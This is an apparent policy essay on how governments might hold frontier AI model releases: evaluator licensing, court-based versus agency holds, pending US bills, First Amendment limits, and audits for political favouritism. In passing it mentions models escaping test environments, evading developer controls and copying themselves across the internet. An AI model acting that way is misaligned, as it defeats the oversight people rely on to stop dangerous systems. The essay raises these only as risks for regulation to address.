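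How to fund outside evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that is about $400 million a year, or 40 times CAISI's budget. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's business, but the managers of its evaluation team may still worry about losing their main client.

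Developers also set the security conditions for their evaluators. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that, after incidents in outside test environments, the company asked everyone testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The request is sensible because such a model could do real damage if it escaped. But a licensing body should write these conditions, so that no developer can use them to shut out a critical tester.

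The White House has encouraged the use of outside evaluators without settling these terms. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a narrow right of redaction. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and eventually, if other checks failed, to a government body. That last step needs limits because an embedded evaluator sees staff messages and internal plans, and a hostile administration could use the reporting channel to search them for material to use against the company. A law could confine reports to the risks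 it names and require the government to put any request for more information in writing.

### How officials could use the licence

A government that can't dismiss an evaluator may still be able to shut it down by delaying its licence, questioning its security or finding fault with reports that helped a disfavoured company. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the commerce secretary, who already oversees CAISI and export controls, would also control the licences of the private evaluators who check CAISI's work. In Ohio, the attorney general, who is elected as a party candidate, would issue the licences.

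American universities have already experienced this kind of pressure. Private accreditors assess them, and their students can receive federal aid only if the government recognises the accreditor. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the education secretary to hold accreditors to account, if necessary by ending their recognition, for diversity standards that the order called unlawful discrimination. That June, during a wider dispute with Columbia University, the Education Department told Columbia's accreditor that the university appeared to fall short of its standards. The accreditor issued a warning to Columbia within weeks. The administration said it was enforcing civil rights law, and the accreditor may have agreed on the merits. But an AI evaluator that depended on a federal licence would face much the same pressure if a department wrote to it about a model.

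The oversight of financial auditors also suggests that private status may not protect a body from political influence. Kalkar and colleagues take the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a model because companies must pay for it and it is formally a private non-profit. But the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members, and the board has had a new chair after each of the last three changes of president.

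Security clearances are a less obvious way for a government to put political pressure on outside evaluators. The US cyber benchmark is classified, so a private evaluator could repeat the government's test only if its staff had clearance. Courts rarely second-guess a refusal to grant it. In April 2025 Trump suspended clearances at the security firm SentinelOne because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted the president's claims about the 2020 election.

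Anthropic's framework could be abused in a similar way. It suggests that the agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. But one listed violation is that the evaluator wasn't qualified or disinterested enough, and another is that it had too little time or access. An official who disliked a favourable report could therefore attack the evaluator instead of the model.

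The remedy is to decide whether to license an evaluator before anyone knows which model it will test. Licences could last five years, with published criteria and automatic approval if the government missed a deadline. Officials could revoke a licence only for listed faults that a quality check had confirmed. The evaluator would then get no new assignments, but its finished reports would remain valid unless the check had found errors in them.

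Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a non-governmental accreditor might be better protected from political changes, and cite the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. They also want evaluators to cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes. Evaluations of everyday harms may be useful to a school or hospital buying software, but release decisions should keep to a closed list of risks.

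### Whether more evaluators would help

Suppose three evaluators test every model, and officials pressure all of them. Each independently has a 20% chance of giving in. The effect of the pressure depends on how many adverse reports are needed to justify a hold.

| Evaluators who must report danger | Chance that pressure makes a safe model fail | Chance that pressure lets a dangerous model pass |
|---|---|---|
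| Any one of three | 49% | 1% |
| Two of three | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 1% | 49% |

With a single evaluator, both figures would be 20%. Adding evaluators therefore protects against both kinds of abuse only under the majority rule. If one adverse report is enough, an official who wants to punish a company can pressure all three evaluators and needs to sway only one.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluators decide independently. If one office licenses all three and can threaten them together, they may all give in or all resist, in which case the chance returns to 20% under every rule. Evaluators can also make the same honest mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers' staff often share professional circles and ideas about AI risk, so three reports may provide little more information than one.

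Foreign institutes are valuable because they answer to different politicians. The US president can't dismiss AISI's director or withdraw its licence. But AISI depends on access that American companies and officials control. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two models, which, as written, would have included British testers. A British minister might also want to please an American company about to invest in London.

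Using several evaluators therefore helps if different institutions control their funding, licences and access. CAISI, AISI and a randomly chosen licensed private evaluator could each run the same preregistered test and publish their scores on the same day, with a hold requiring two adverse results. An official could still pressure one of them, but its result would then differ from the other two. If Washington blocked AISI's access to one company's model but not another's, the missing score would also be public.

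## Turning a test result into a decision that can be challenged

When evaluators report that a model is dangerous, somebody still has to order a hold, and the developer needs a way to contest it. Legislators can choose among three main designs, which differ in who has to act first. An official could stop the model at once and leave the developer to sue. An agency could stop it for a few days, but the order would lapse unless a court confirmed it. Or only a court could stop it, after hearing the agency's case.

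### One release under three laws

Suppose a developer called Alder plans to launch a closed model on day 2. Evaluators finish testing on day 0 and find that the model gives untrained people workable instructions for making a pathogen. Alder repairs the safeguards by day 20, and the evaluators confirm the repair on day 22.

| Day | An official can stop it at once | An agency's order lapses after ten days unless a court confirms it | Only a court can stop it |
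|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Official forbids the launch | Agency forbids the launch | Agency prepares its case |
| 1 | Hold continues | Hold continues | Agency asks a judge for a stop |
| 2 | Hold continues | Agency sends the court its evidence | Alder launches the model |
| 3 | Hold continues | Hold continues | Judge orders a temporary stop |
| 9 | Hold continues | Judge confirms the order | Judge extends the stop after a full hearing |
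| 22 | Official lifts the order | Order ends | Order ends |
| **Days on sale while dangerous** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

Most developers would probably wait if evaluators told them this, but the law also has to cover a developer that won't. For many dangers, one day on sale may be tolerable because Alder can switch off a closed model. One day is much worse if the danger is help with a pathogen, because a single user could save the instructions. If Alder had published the model's weights, the judge's order on day 3 would achieve very little.

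Now suppose the model scores below every threshold, and the official wants to punish Alder because its chief executive funds the opposition.

| Day | An official can stop it at once | An agency's order lapses after ten days unless a court confirms it | Only a court can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Official forbids the launch, citing national security | Agency forbids the launch | Agency prepares its case |
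| 1 | Hold continues | Hold continues | Agency asks a judge for a stop |
| 2 | Hold continues | Agency sends the court thin evidence | Alder launches the model |
| 3 | Alder sues | Hold continues | Judge refuses the request |
| 9 | Hold continues | Judge refuses to confirm the order, and Alder launches | Model stays on sale |
| 20 | Judge suspends the order, and Alder launches | Model stays on sale | Model stays on sale |
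| **Days of sales lost** | **18** | **7** | **0** |

The 17 days between Alder's lawsuit and the ruling match the time Judge Lin took to grant Anthropic an injunction in March 2026. If the model earns $10 million a day, the hold costs Alder $180 million under the first law and $70 million under the second. If refusing a demand raises the chance of a hold by 20 percentage points, officials could extract concessions worth up to $36 million under the first law, or $14 million under the second. If only a court can stop the model, they could extract concessions worth little more than the legal fees.

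The designs differ most when the court is slow. The federal appeals court in Washington took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's other case, while the Pentagon's designation stayed in force. If an official can stop a model at once, the government has no reason to hurry, because a slow court prolongs the hold. If the order lapses unless a court confirms it, delay ends the hold, which gives the agency a strong reason to produce its evidence quickly. None of the designs helps much if judges accept whatever the government tells them about security.

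The president can now dismiss the head of an American evaluator, but not a judge. Judges know little about AI, but they don't have to measure anything themselves. If the evaluator published a fingerprint of its test file in advance, a judge can check that the file matches it, that the score crossed the threshold, and that officials treated other models with similar scores the same way.

The best arrangement is probably to require a court order for most holds, but let an agency issue a temporary order when a few days of availability could cause irreversible harm, such as the spread of a pathogen recipe or dangerous weights. The law would also have to stop the agency from renewing an expired order on the same facts.

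### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic's June 2026 framework suggests four safeguards for a government power to block models, and leaves legislators to choose among them:

- **Court enforcement.** The agency can't impose a remedy itself and has to sue for one. If a catastrophe is imminent, it could act provisionally, but the remedy would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. Courts could fast-track the lawsuit instead.
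- **Limited grounds.** The agency can act only on four violations: missing reports or evaluations, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator with too little time or access, and a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.
- **Equal treatment.** Models with equivalent capabilities have to meet the same standards.
- **Expedited review.** A developer can challenge a remedy in court on a fast schedule.

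Only the last of the four violations concerns danger. The others concern paperwork and the evaluator, yet the remedy for any violation can be to forbid the developer from releasing further covered models until it corrects the fault. An official could therefore delay a harmless model because a report on an older one was late. Fines would be a better remedy for late reports.

Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to the press accounts summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's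 controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other "department, agency, or officer" could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

Under this court-only design, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable in June before Anthropic had to withdraw anything. But the 72 hours allowed for notice could delay action against a real danger. If Alder's evaluators waited until day 3 to report, and the agency and the judge then took as long as before, the judge would act on day 6, after the model had been on sale for four days. The law could fix this by requiring immediate notice or by forbidding a launch until the notice period ends.

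### Whether 50 people and $1 billion are the right numbers

TechCrunch, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, called the dangers in the draft "a little bit far afield" from the industry's recent worries about AI agents hacking into other companies' systems. Politico noted that none of the incidents companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 appeared to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. This criticism is only partly right, because the draft concerns the harm a model might do, and a break-in that did little damage could still be evidence of a serious risk. But an agency would have to persuade a judge that the next break-in might soon cause $1 billion in damage.

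A bigger problem is that the numbers measure only the size of the harm. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping to kill 60 people meets the casualty test, and so does one with the same chance of helping to kill a million, though the expected death tolls are 0.06 and 1,000. The draft requires the risk to be "foreseeable" and "imminent", but neither word sets a minimum probability, which leaves room to argue for almost any answer. The numbers came from California's SB 53, where they help determine what companies must report. An imprecise definition does less damage in a reporting law than in one that can take a product off the market.

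The threshold may also be too high for some dangers and too low for others. A model that could help kill 40 people in one attack would fall below it. Yet $1 billion is a low threshold for cyberattacks, since the US government estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack caused $10 billion in damage. An official could plausibly argue that any model good at hacking might contribute to a similar attack.

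Legislators could keep the harm figures to state what the power is for, and add a minimum likelihood. Published test standards would then translate both into threshold scores, so the judge would have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold rather than imagine how a disaster might unfold.

### Whether a developer should write the rules

Anthropic would benefit from its own draft. The clause barring other officials from suspending models would protect the company from another letter like June's, and the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) discusses Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development. Karpf agrees that unregulated competition among AI companies is likely to end badly and says Amodei's concern may be genuine. But Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell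 shares to the public, and Karpf argues that the chief executive of such a company should have less power over the rules. Karpf wrote before the draft became public, but the objection applies to it too.

Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (National Review) that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

A rule isn't bad just because the company proposing it would benefit. A requirement to persuade a judge would protect every developer, including Anthropic's rivals, and the company that suffered the June hold has good reason to know where the law is weak. The proposal deserves more suspicion where a frontier developer's interests differ from the public's, such as on how high to set the harm threshold and which state laws it would override. Legislators could adopt the court procedure and take their thresholds from people with no stake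 in the companies. They should also publish the drafts they receive from industry, because secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a company is advising legislators or capturing them. Anthropic's draft was confidential until Politico obtained it.

### The bills in Congress

By the autumn of 2026, members of Congress had produced several rival proposals for a power to block models.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds | Last reported status |
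|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | Confidential draft, October |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Nearly the same figures | In a House committee, September |
| Senate draft | The government, with details unsettled | A model that the government judges unsafe | No published text, September |
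| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | Loss of control that could cause catastrophic harm | Introduced in the House, July |

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the secretary found the danger too urgent.

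A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. But the secretary, or an official the secretary chose, would also run the hearing. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it repeatedly with new findings each time.

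A judge could review a provisional order only after the secretary had issued a final one, except on claims that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. Suppose the secretary acts against Alder for political reasons on day 0 and Alder asks for a hearing on day 1. The secretary could uphold the order as late as day 31, then let it lapse on day 38 without issuing a final one. Alder would have lost 36 days of sales, worth $360 million, and no judge would have examined the evidence. The June hold on Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, so a similar hold under this bill could end without ordinary court review.

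Several other provisions would leave room for favouritism:

- The secretary has to apply published test methods before making a finding, but only if the secretary has published any. A secretary who wanted more freedom could publish none.
- An order can apply to "categories of persons", which would seem to allow another ban on foreign users.
- The bill excludes harm from information that is already public, but not if the only other source is another AI model. Anthropic's argument that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws as Fable might therefore have failed.
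- The secretary has to publish final orders but not provisional ones, although congressional committees would receive a copy within three days.

The bill also has protections that the June letter lacked. Every order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the hold, and the secretary would have to lift the hold once the developer met those conditions. The secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. No federal official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That last clause is valuable, but an official could still return to export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

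Penalties for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and wilful violations would be crimes. Few developers would risk ignoring an order, even one they thought unlawful, which makes the timing of court review more important.

The hold would become a lapsing order of the kind in Alder's timeline if the bill cut the 45 days to about ten and required the secretary to seek a judge's confirmation within that time. The bill's rules on reasons, repeat orders and lifting the hold could stay as they are.

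The Senate's version was less settled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. A duty of care is too general to be a safe basis for holds. It makes more sense in a lawsuit after an injury, when a court can examine what the company did.

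The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. All three serve at the president's pleasure, so consultation would be a weak check on a president who wanted to punish a developer. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model taking a risky action that its developer didn't intend. Read literally, this definition could include an agent deleting the wrong files. The bill's reach therefore depends heavily on how strictly officials apply its requirement of catastrophic harm.

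In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) argues that kill switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. There is still a good case for making developers build the switch, because they may need to stop an AI agent that is copying itself across the internet. But developers can have the technical means to shut a model down without any one official having the legal power to order it.

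None of these bills is likely to become law in its current form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) still listed that bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will die, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), but President Trump can veto anything they pass.

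### Disclosure and congressional override

The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. These limits would apply whichever law the president used, closing the gap in the FRONTIER Act. The Center worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Disclosure would help a great deal, especially if the government had to list the models it cleared as well as those it held back.

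A congressional override would be harder to use. Since *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, Congress hasn't been able to cancel an executive decision by a simple vote of one or both houses. It has to pass a law, which the president who ordered the hold could veto. Congress could get around this by making every hold expire after, say, 60 days unless it passed a law to extend it. But legislators would then be voting on a single company's product, with that company and its rivals lobbying them. They are no better placed than a president to judge it impartially, so courts should decide individual cases and Congress should limit itself to setting general rules.

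### Limits that apply without an order

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes beyond the June framework by proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and government powers over the pace of development. The speed limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself.

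A fixed wait for everyone leaves less to bargain over than a case-by-case hold, because once the rule is in force, no official has to decide to use it. Officials would still need a neutral definition of a "much stronger" model, because that definition could single out one company just as a compute threshold can.

Amodei would also let the government block risky training. This is harder to do fairly, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Officials would have to rely on forecasts, which are easier to manipulate than test scores and harder for a judge to check. The grounds for blocking training therefore need to be narrower than those for blocking a release.

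### The free-market objection

Some people think the state should have no power to block a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes a version of this view associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. It holds that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, so their rules tend to be both burdensome and ineffective. Officials also abuse their powers, and free-marketeers can find plenty of evidence of this in the events of 2026. Londono (2026) takes a more moderate position in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, and expects the threat of a veto to push the new Congress towards light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

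Amodei replies that ignorance was a good reason to wait in 2023 and 2024, when it wasn't clear what form the risks would take, but that models such as Mythos have since shown what they can do. This answers the point about information better than the point about abuse, because an official who understands the risks can still use them as a pretext.

A better answer to the worry about abuse is that the government already has the power to block a model. It forced one off the US market in June 2026 without any AI licensing law, and it would keep its export controls if Congress did nothing. Someone who distrusts officials should therefore want a statute that lets them act only in specified cases. A consistent libertarian could reply that Congress should remove the old powers instead. That would improve on the present position for most releases, but it would leave the government unable to act in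 the rare case where a model really could help someone start a pandemic.

Lawsuits after the event are the usual free-market alternative to advance controls, but they fail when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. US agencies typically value a life saved at about $13 million when they assess new rules. On that basis, an engineered pandemic that killed a million people would do about $13 trillion of harm, far more than any AI developer could pay. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to worry about larger disasters. The same is true of its insurers.

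The objection is right, however, that officials are poorly placed to judge how useful a new model will be, or how many security teams would have used it to repair software during a hold. They should therefore have the power to act only on a few extreme dangers, not a general power to weigh the benefits and risks of each release. Congress could also make the government pay for sales lost under a provisional order that a court refuses to confirm. In Alder's political case, the government would owe $70 million, which would come from public funds but might attract attention. This liability might make officials hesitate over a real danger, so perhaps the government should pay only if the court finds that they had no reasonable basis for the order.

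### Why export-control letters are hard to challenge

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions by most US agencies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the export regulations, exempts most decisions made under it from that review and from public consultation. A company that receives one of the letters Rozenshtein describes therefore can't use the usual argument that the government lacked evidence or treated similar companies differently. A case about the June letter would have had no direct equivalent of Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon had acted arbitrarily.

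A company can still bring two kinds of challenge. It can argue that the statute doesn't cover the action, for example because using a model over the internet isn't an export. Courts accept such arguments only when an agency has clearly exceeded its powers. The company can also argue that the government has violated the Constitution, which no export law can permit.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *GOVERNING AI R&D*, conclude that Congress would have to explicitly grant any new power to block models, partly because the Supreme Court is sceptical of agencies that find sweeping powers in old statutes. They also advise legislators to define what developers are entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A law could, for instance, give developers the right to release any model that stays below every threshold. The Constitution's guarantee of due process would then normally require officials to give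 notice and a hearing before taking that right away.

### How far releasing a model counts as speech

Constitutional protection depends partly on whether a model is speech, which courts haven't settled. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the government also tried to restrict through export licences. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and two courts sided with him, reasoning that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The appeals court distinguished source code from object code, which only instructs a machine, but its decision isn't binding today. Later rulings in *Junger v. Daley* and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* protected the expressive side of code while letting the government regulate what the code does.

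Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers write to train and run a model, because engineers read and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, because nobody communicates ideas by reading trillions of numbers. It probably does protect text that people produce with a model, they think, as it does other speech made with tools. Listeners also have rights, and in 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive Communist propaganda from abroad.

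On this analysis, a court would give more weight to the reason for a hold than to the hold itself. It would probably let the government stop a model because it can break into hospital networks, which is something the software does. It would be much more hostile to a hold meant to change what the model says about the president. A ban on pathogen instructions falls between the two, because the danger comes from what the model says but the government's reasons are exceptionally strong.

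### What *Freedman v. Maryland* requires

Stopping speech before anyone can hear it is a prior restraint, which US courts usually presume unconstitutional. They have been more willing to accept licensing schemes with strict procedures. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold an approval system for AI models on that basis, even if they treat models as speech.

The procedures come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and the state prosecuted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved it. The Court overturned the conviction and set three conditions for film censorship. The censor, not the exhibitor, has to go to court and prove that the law doesn't protect the film. Any restraint before the ruling has to be brief and do no more than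 preserve the existing situation. The court has to decide promptly.

An agency order that lapses unless a court confirms it is close to a modern version of these rules, because the agency has to go to court, the hold is short, and the judge has a deadline. The FRONTIER Act would fare badly under *Freedman*, if it applied, because a provisional order could last 45 days and the developer would have to bring the case.

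*Freedman* might not apply, because the Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a permit scheme unconcerned with the content of speech doesn't need all of *Freedman*'s procedures. Such a scheme does need standards clear enough to guide officials and let courts review their decisions. The government would argue that a hacking threshold is also unconcerned with content. Drafters could avoid that argument by following *Freedman* anyway, since its conditions would be worth having even if models weren't speech.

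### Pressure and retaliation

Officials can also get what they want without issuing an order. The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, had offered to overlook an insurer's other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on their behalf. Officials may still try to persuade companies, and courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

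The ruling would clearly cover an official who told a cloud provider to drop a developer that had criticised the president. It fits the request to delay GPT-5.6 less well. That request came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so OpenAI had reason to see a threat, but the government wasn't obviously trying to suppress anyone's opinions. OpenAI also agreed to the delay, and companies that give in rarely sue. Users who lose access would struggle to bring their own case, because they would have to prove that the delay was caused by the government and not by the company's own judgement. Even someone with a winning argument may not get damages. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from them because the law hadn't been clear enough at the time.

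This is another reason to require officials to put their requests in writing. A law could also state that a developer's refusal of an informal request is never grounds for a hold. Officials would then have to either seek voluntary compliance or take their evidence to a judge.

If the government puts a hold on a model after its developer criticises the government, the developer can claim retaliation, as Anthropic did successfully before Judge Lin. The developer has to show that its speech was protected and led to the hold. But the government can defend itself by proving that it would have imposed the hold anyway, a rule the Supreme Court established in a 1977 case about a schoolteacher who had called a radio station. A hold on a model with a real flaw could therefore survive even if the official who ordered it welcomed the chance to punish the developer.

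The Court has been stricter still about retaliatory arrests. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), it held that a valid reason for an arrest usually defeats a retaliation claim, unless the person can show that police typically did not arrest others for the same conduct. If judges applied similar reasoning to AI, a developer that failed a test would need evidence that officials had cleared a competitor's model with the same fault. The developer wouldn't have that evidence, because it is in the government's records of other companies' tests.

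## Checking whether vetting has treated developers alike

A developer can't see how officials treated its rivals, but an auditor with access to every file can compare the cases. The auditor also needs a rule to judge them by. When the government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, there was no agreed threshold. As Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* pointed out, this made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attack on a company that officials disliked.

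### The records an auditor needs

Officials should keep the same kinds of records on every model they review, including those they clear quickly, because favouritism may be visible only in the records of cleared models.

| Record | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Dates of submission, testing, decision and release | Whether one company waited longer, or a rule changed during its review |
| Every test run, including abandoned ones | Whether officials cited only the results that suited them |
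| Elicitation effort: staff hours, attempts, tokens and tools | Whether testers worked harder on one company's model |
| Results, with all drafts | Whether anyone changed a finding after the testers signed it |
| Reasons, written at the time of the decision | Whether the same reasons fit models that officials cleared |
| Contacts with political offices, developers and their rivals | Whether a decision followed a call or a meeting |
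| Exceptions, such as skipped tests or extended deadlines | Who got leniency, and who asked for it |

The Commerce Department's handling of tariff exemptions shows how easily such records go missing. In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, and companies could ask the department to exempt products that American producers couldn't supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, decided the requests based on advice from another Commerce agency.

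Commerce OIG's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021) examined 115 of the 9,282 decided exclusion requests to which American producers had objected. In 67 of them, the advising agency hadn't recorded how it judged whether American supply was sufficient. Its senior officials could change a recommendation without giving a reason, and staff then altered the file to support the change. In one case, the agency recommended denial although two technical experts favoured approval, and its officials couldn't explain why. The bureau also changed its published reasons for several denials without announcing the changes, in some cases to correct errors that the auditors had found.

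Records of contacts were worse. Commerce OIG's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) covers more than 100 meetings and calls between officials and interested parties over 13 months, none of which had an official record of the subjects discussed. The bureau also changed one of its review criteria within days of hearing from a company that opposed exemptions. The inspector general said this gave the appearance of improper influence, which is weaker than finding that influence occurred.

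A contacts log is practical. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 232 Ex Parte Communications* lists outside contacts about the metal tariffs by name and date, including one from a member of Congress in May 2020. In AI vetting, the log would have to cover more than the evaluator's own office. According to Axios, Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary signed the June letter, and a log that covered only CAISI could have missed both.

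### Why counting holds proves little

Suppose officials review 12 models over two years. They hold three of the four models from Alder, the developer whose chief executive funds the opposition, and one of the eight from other developers. This difference looks like strong evidence of political bias.

There are 495 ways to choose four models from 12. In 32 of them, three of the four are Alder's (four ways to choose Alder's three, times eight ways to choose the other one), and in one more, all four are. If the holds fell at random, the chance of a pattern at least this lopsided would be

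(4 × 8 + 1) / 495 = 33/495 ≈ 7%.

Unbiased officials would therefore produce such a pattern about one time in 15. The evidence is weaker still if nobody named Alder as the likely target beforehand. If three developers made four models each, the chance that unbiased officials would give one of them at least three of the holds is 20%.

A random draw from all 12 models is also the wrong benchmark, because officials should be holding the dangerous ones. Suppose six of the 12 were very good at hacking, including all four of Alder's, and officials held four of those six at random. Alder would then receive at least three of the holds 60% of the time.

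Small numbers can also hide real bias. Suppose officials' dislike of Alder triples the odds that they hold any one of its models. By the usual 5% standard, the result would be significant only if all four holds fell on Alder, which would happen about 3% of the time. An auditor who relied on the count would miss the bias the other 97% of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" should not reassure anyone.

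A longer record would help. If officials reviewed 24 models in the same proportions, and six of eight holds fell on Alder, the probability of a pattern that lopsided arising by chance would drop to about 0.5%. But building that record could take years, and it still wouldn't rule out the innocent explanation that Alder's models were more dangerous.

### Comparing similar models

A better method is to match each held model with models that had similar scores on the same tests at about the same time. Say officials held a model from Alder that solved 31 of 50 hacking tasks, a month after clearing a model from its rival Birch that solved 30. A difference of one task is well within the margin of error, so hacking ability can't explain why the decisions differed. Safeguards might explain it if testers needed 40 hours to break Birch's and only two to break Alder's. If the files show no such difference,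 officials need to explain why they held one model and cleared the other.

One unexplained pair can be better evidence of bias than the total number of holds, because it rules out the most likely innocent explanation. It could still be an honest mistake. Five independent pairs that all went against Alder would be harder to explain that way, since the chance of that without bias is one in 32.

Matching works only if testers worked equally hard on both models. The auditor should therefore compare the elicitation logs first and, if the effort was unequal, have a second team rerun the tests.

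The auditor can also treat each written reason as a rule and apply it to every model on file. If officials held Alder's model because "a known technique defeats its safeguards", the auditor lists the other models with known bypasses. If there were eight and officials held none of them, the stated reason can't be the whole reason. Officials may reply that Alder's bypass was more serious, but they should have recorded that in the file before the decision. This check needs no statistics and works even after a single hold, but not for a reason such as "national security concerns", which could apply to any model.

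### Scoring without the developer's name

Auditors can test for bias in the scoring by having a second team rescore the same answers with the developer's name removed. Suppose the original testers marked 60 of 200 answers from Alder's model as dangerous, and the second team marks only 45. For Birch's model, the figures are 41 and 42. If the second team were just more lenient, Birch's count should have dropped too, so the name may have influenced the original testers. Blind scoring matters most where people have to use judgement, such as when deciding how much a biology answer would help a novice. It adds little when a computer checks whether an attack worked.

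The second team would often need security clearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models under the June order. These centres have secure premises and don't depend on developers' money, so they could do the blind scoring as well. But they depend on government contracts, so they protect better against industry capture than against political pressure.

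Hiding the identity of a well-known model from scorers is difficult. Models sometimes name themselves in their answers, and each has characteristic phrasing, layout and refusals that regular users recognise. In 2025 Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained software to tell which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97% of the time. Much of the pattern remained after another model rewrote or translated the text. Scorers can also identify a model from context, for example if its scores match those in a company's launch announcement. With only a handful of frontier developers, a scorer who guesses will often be right.

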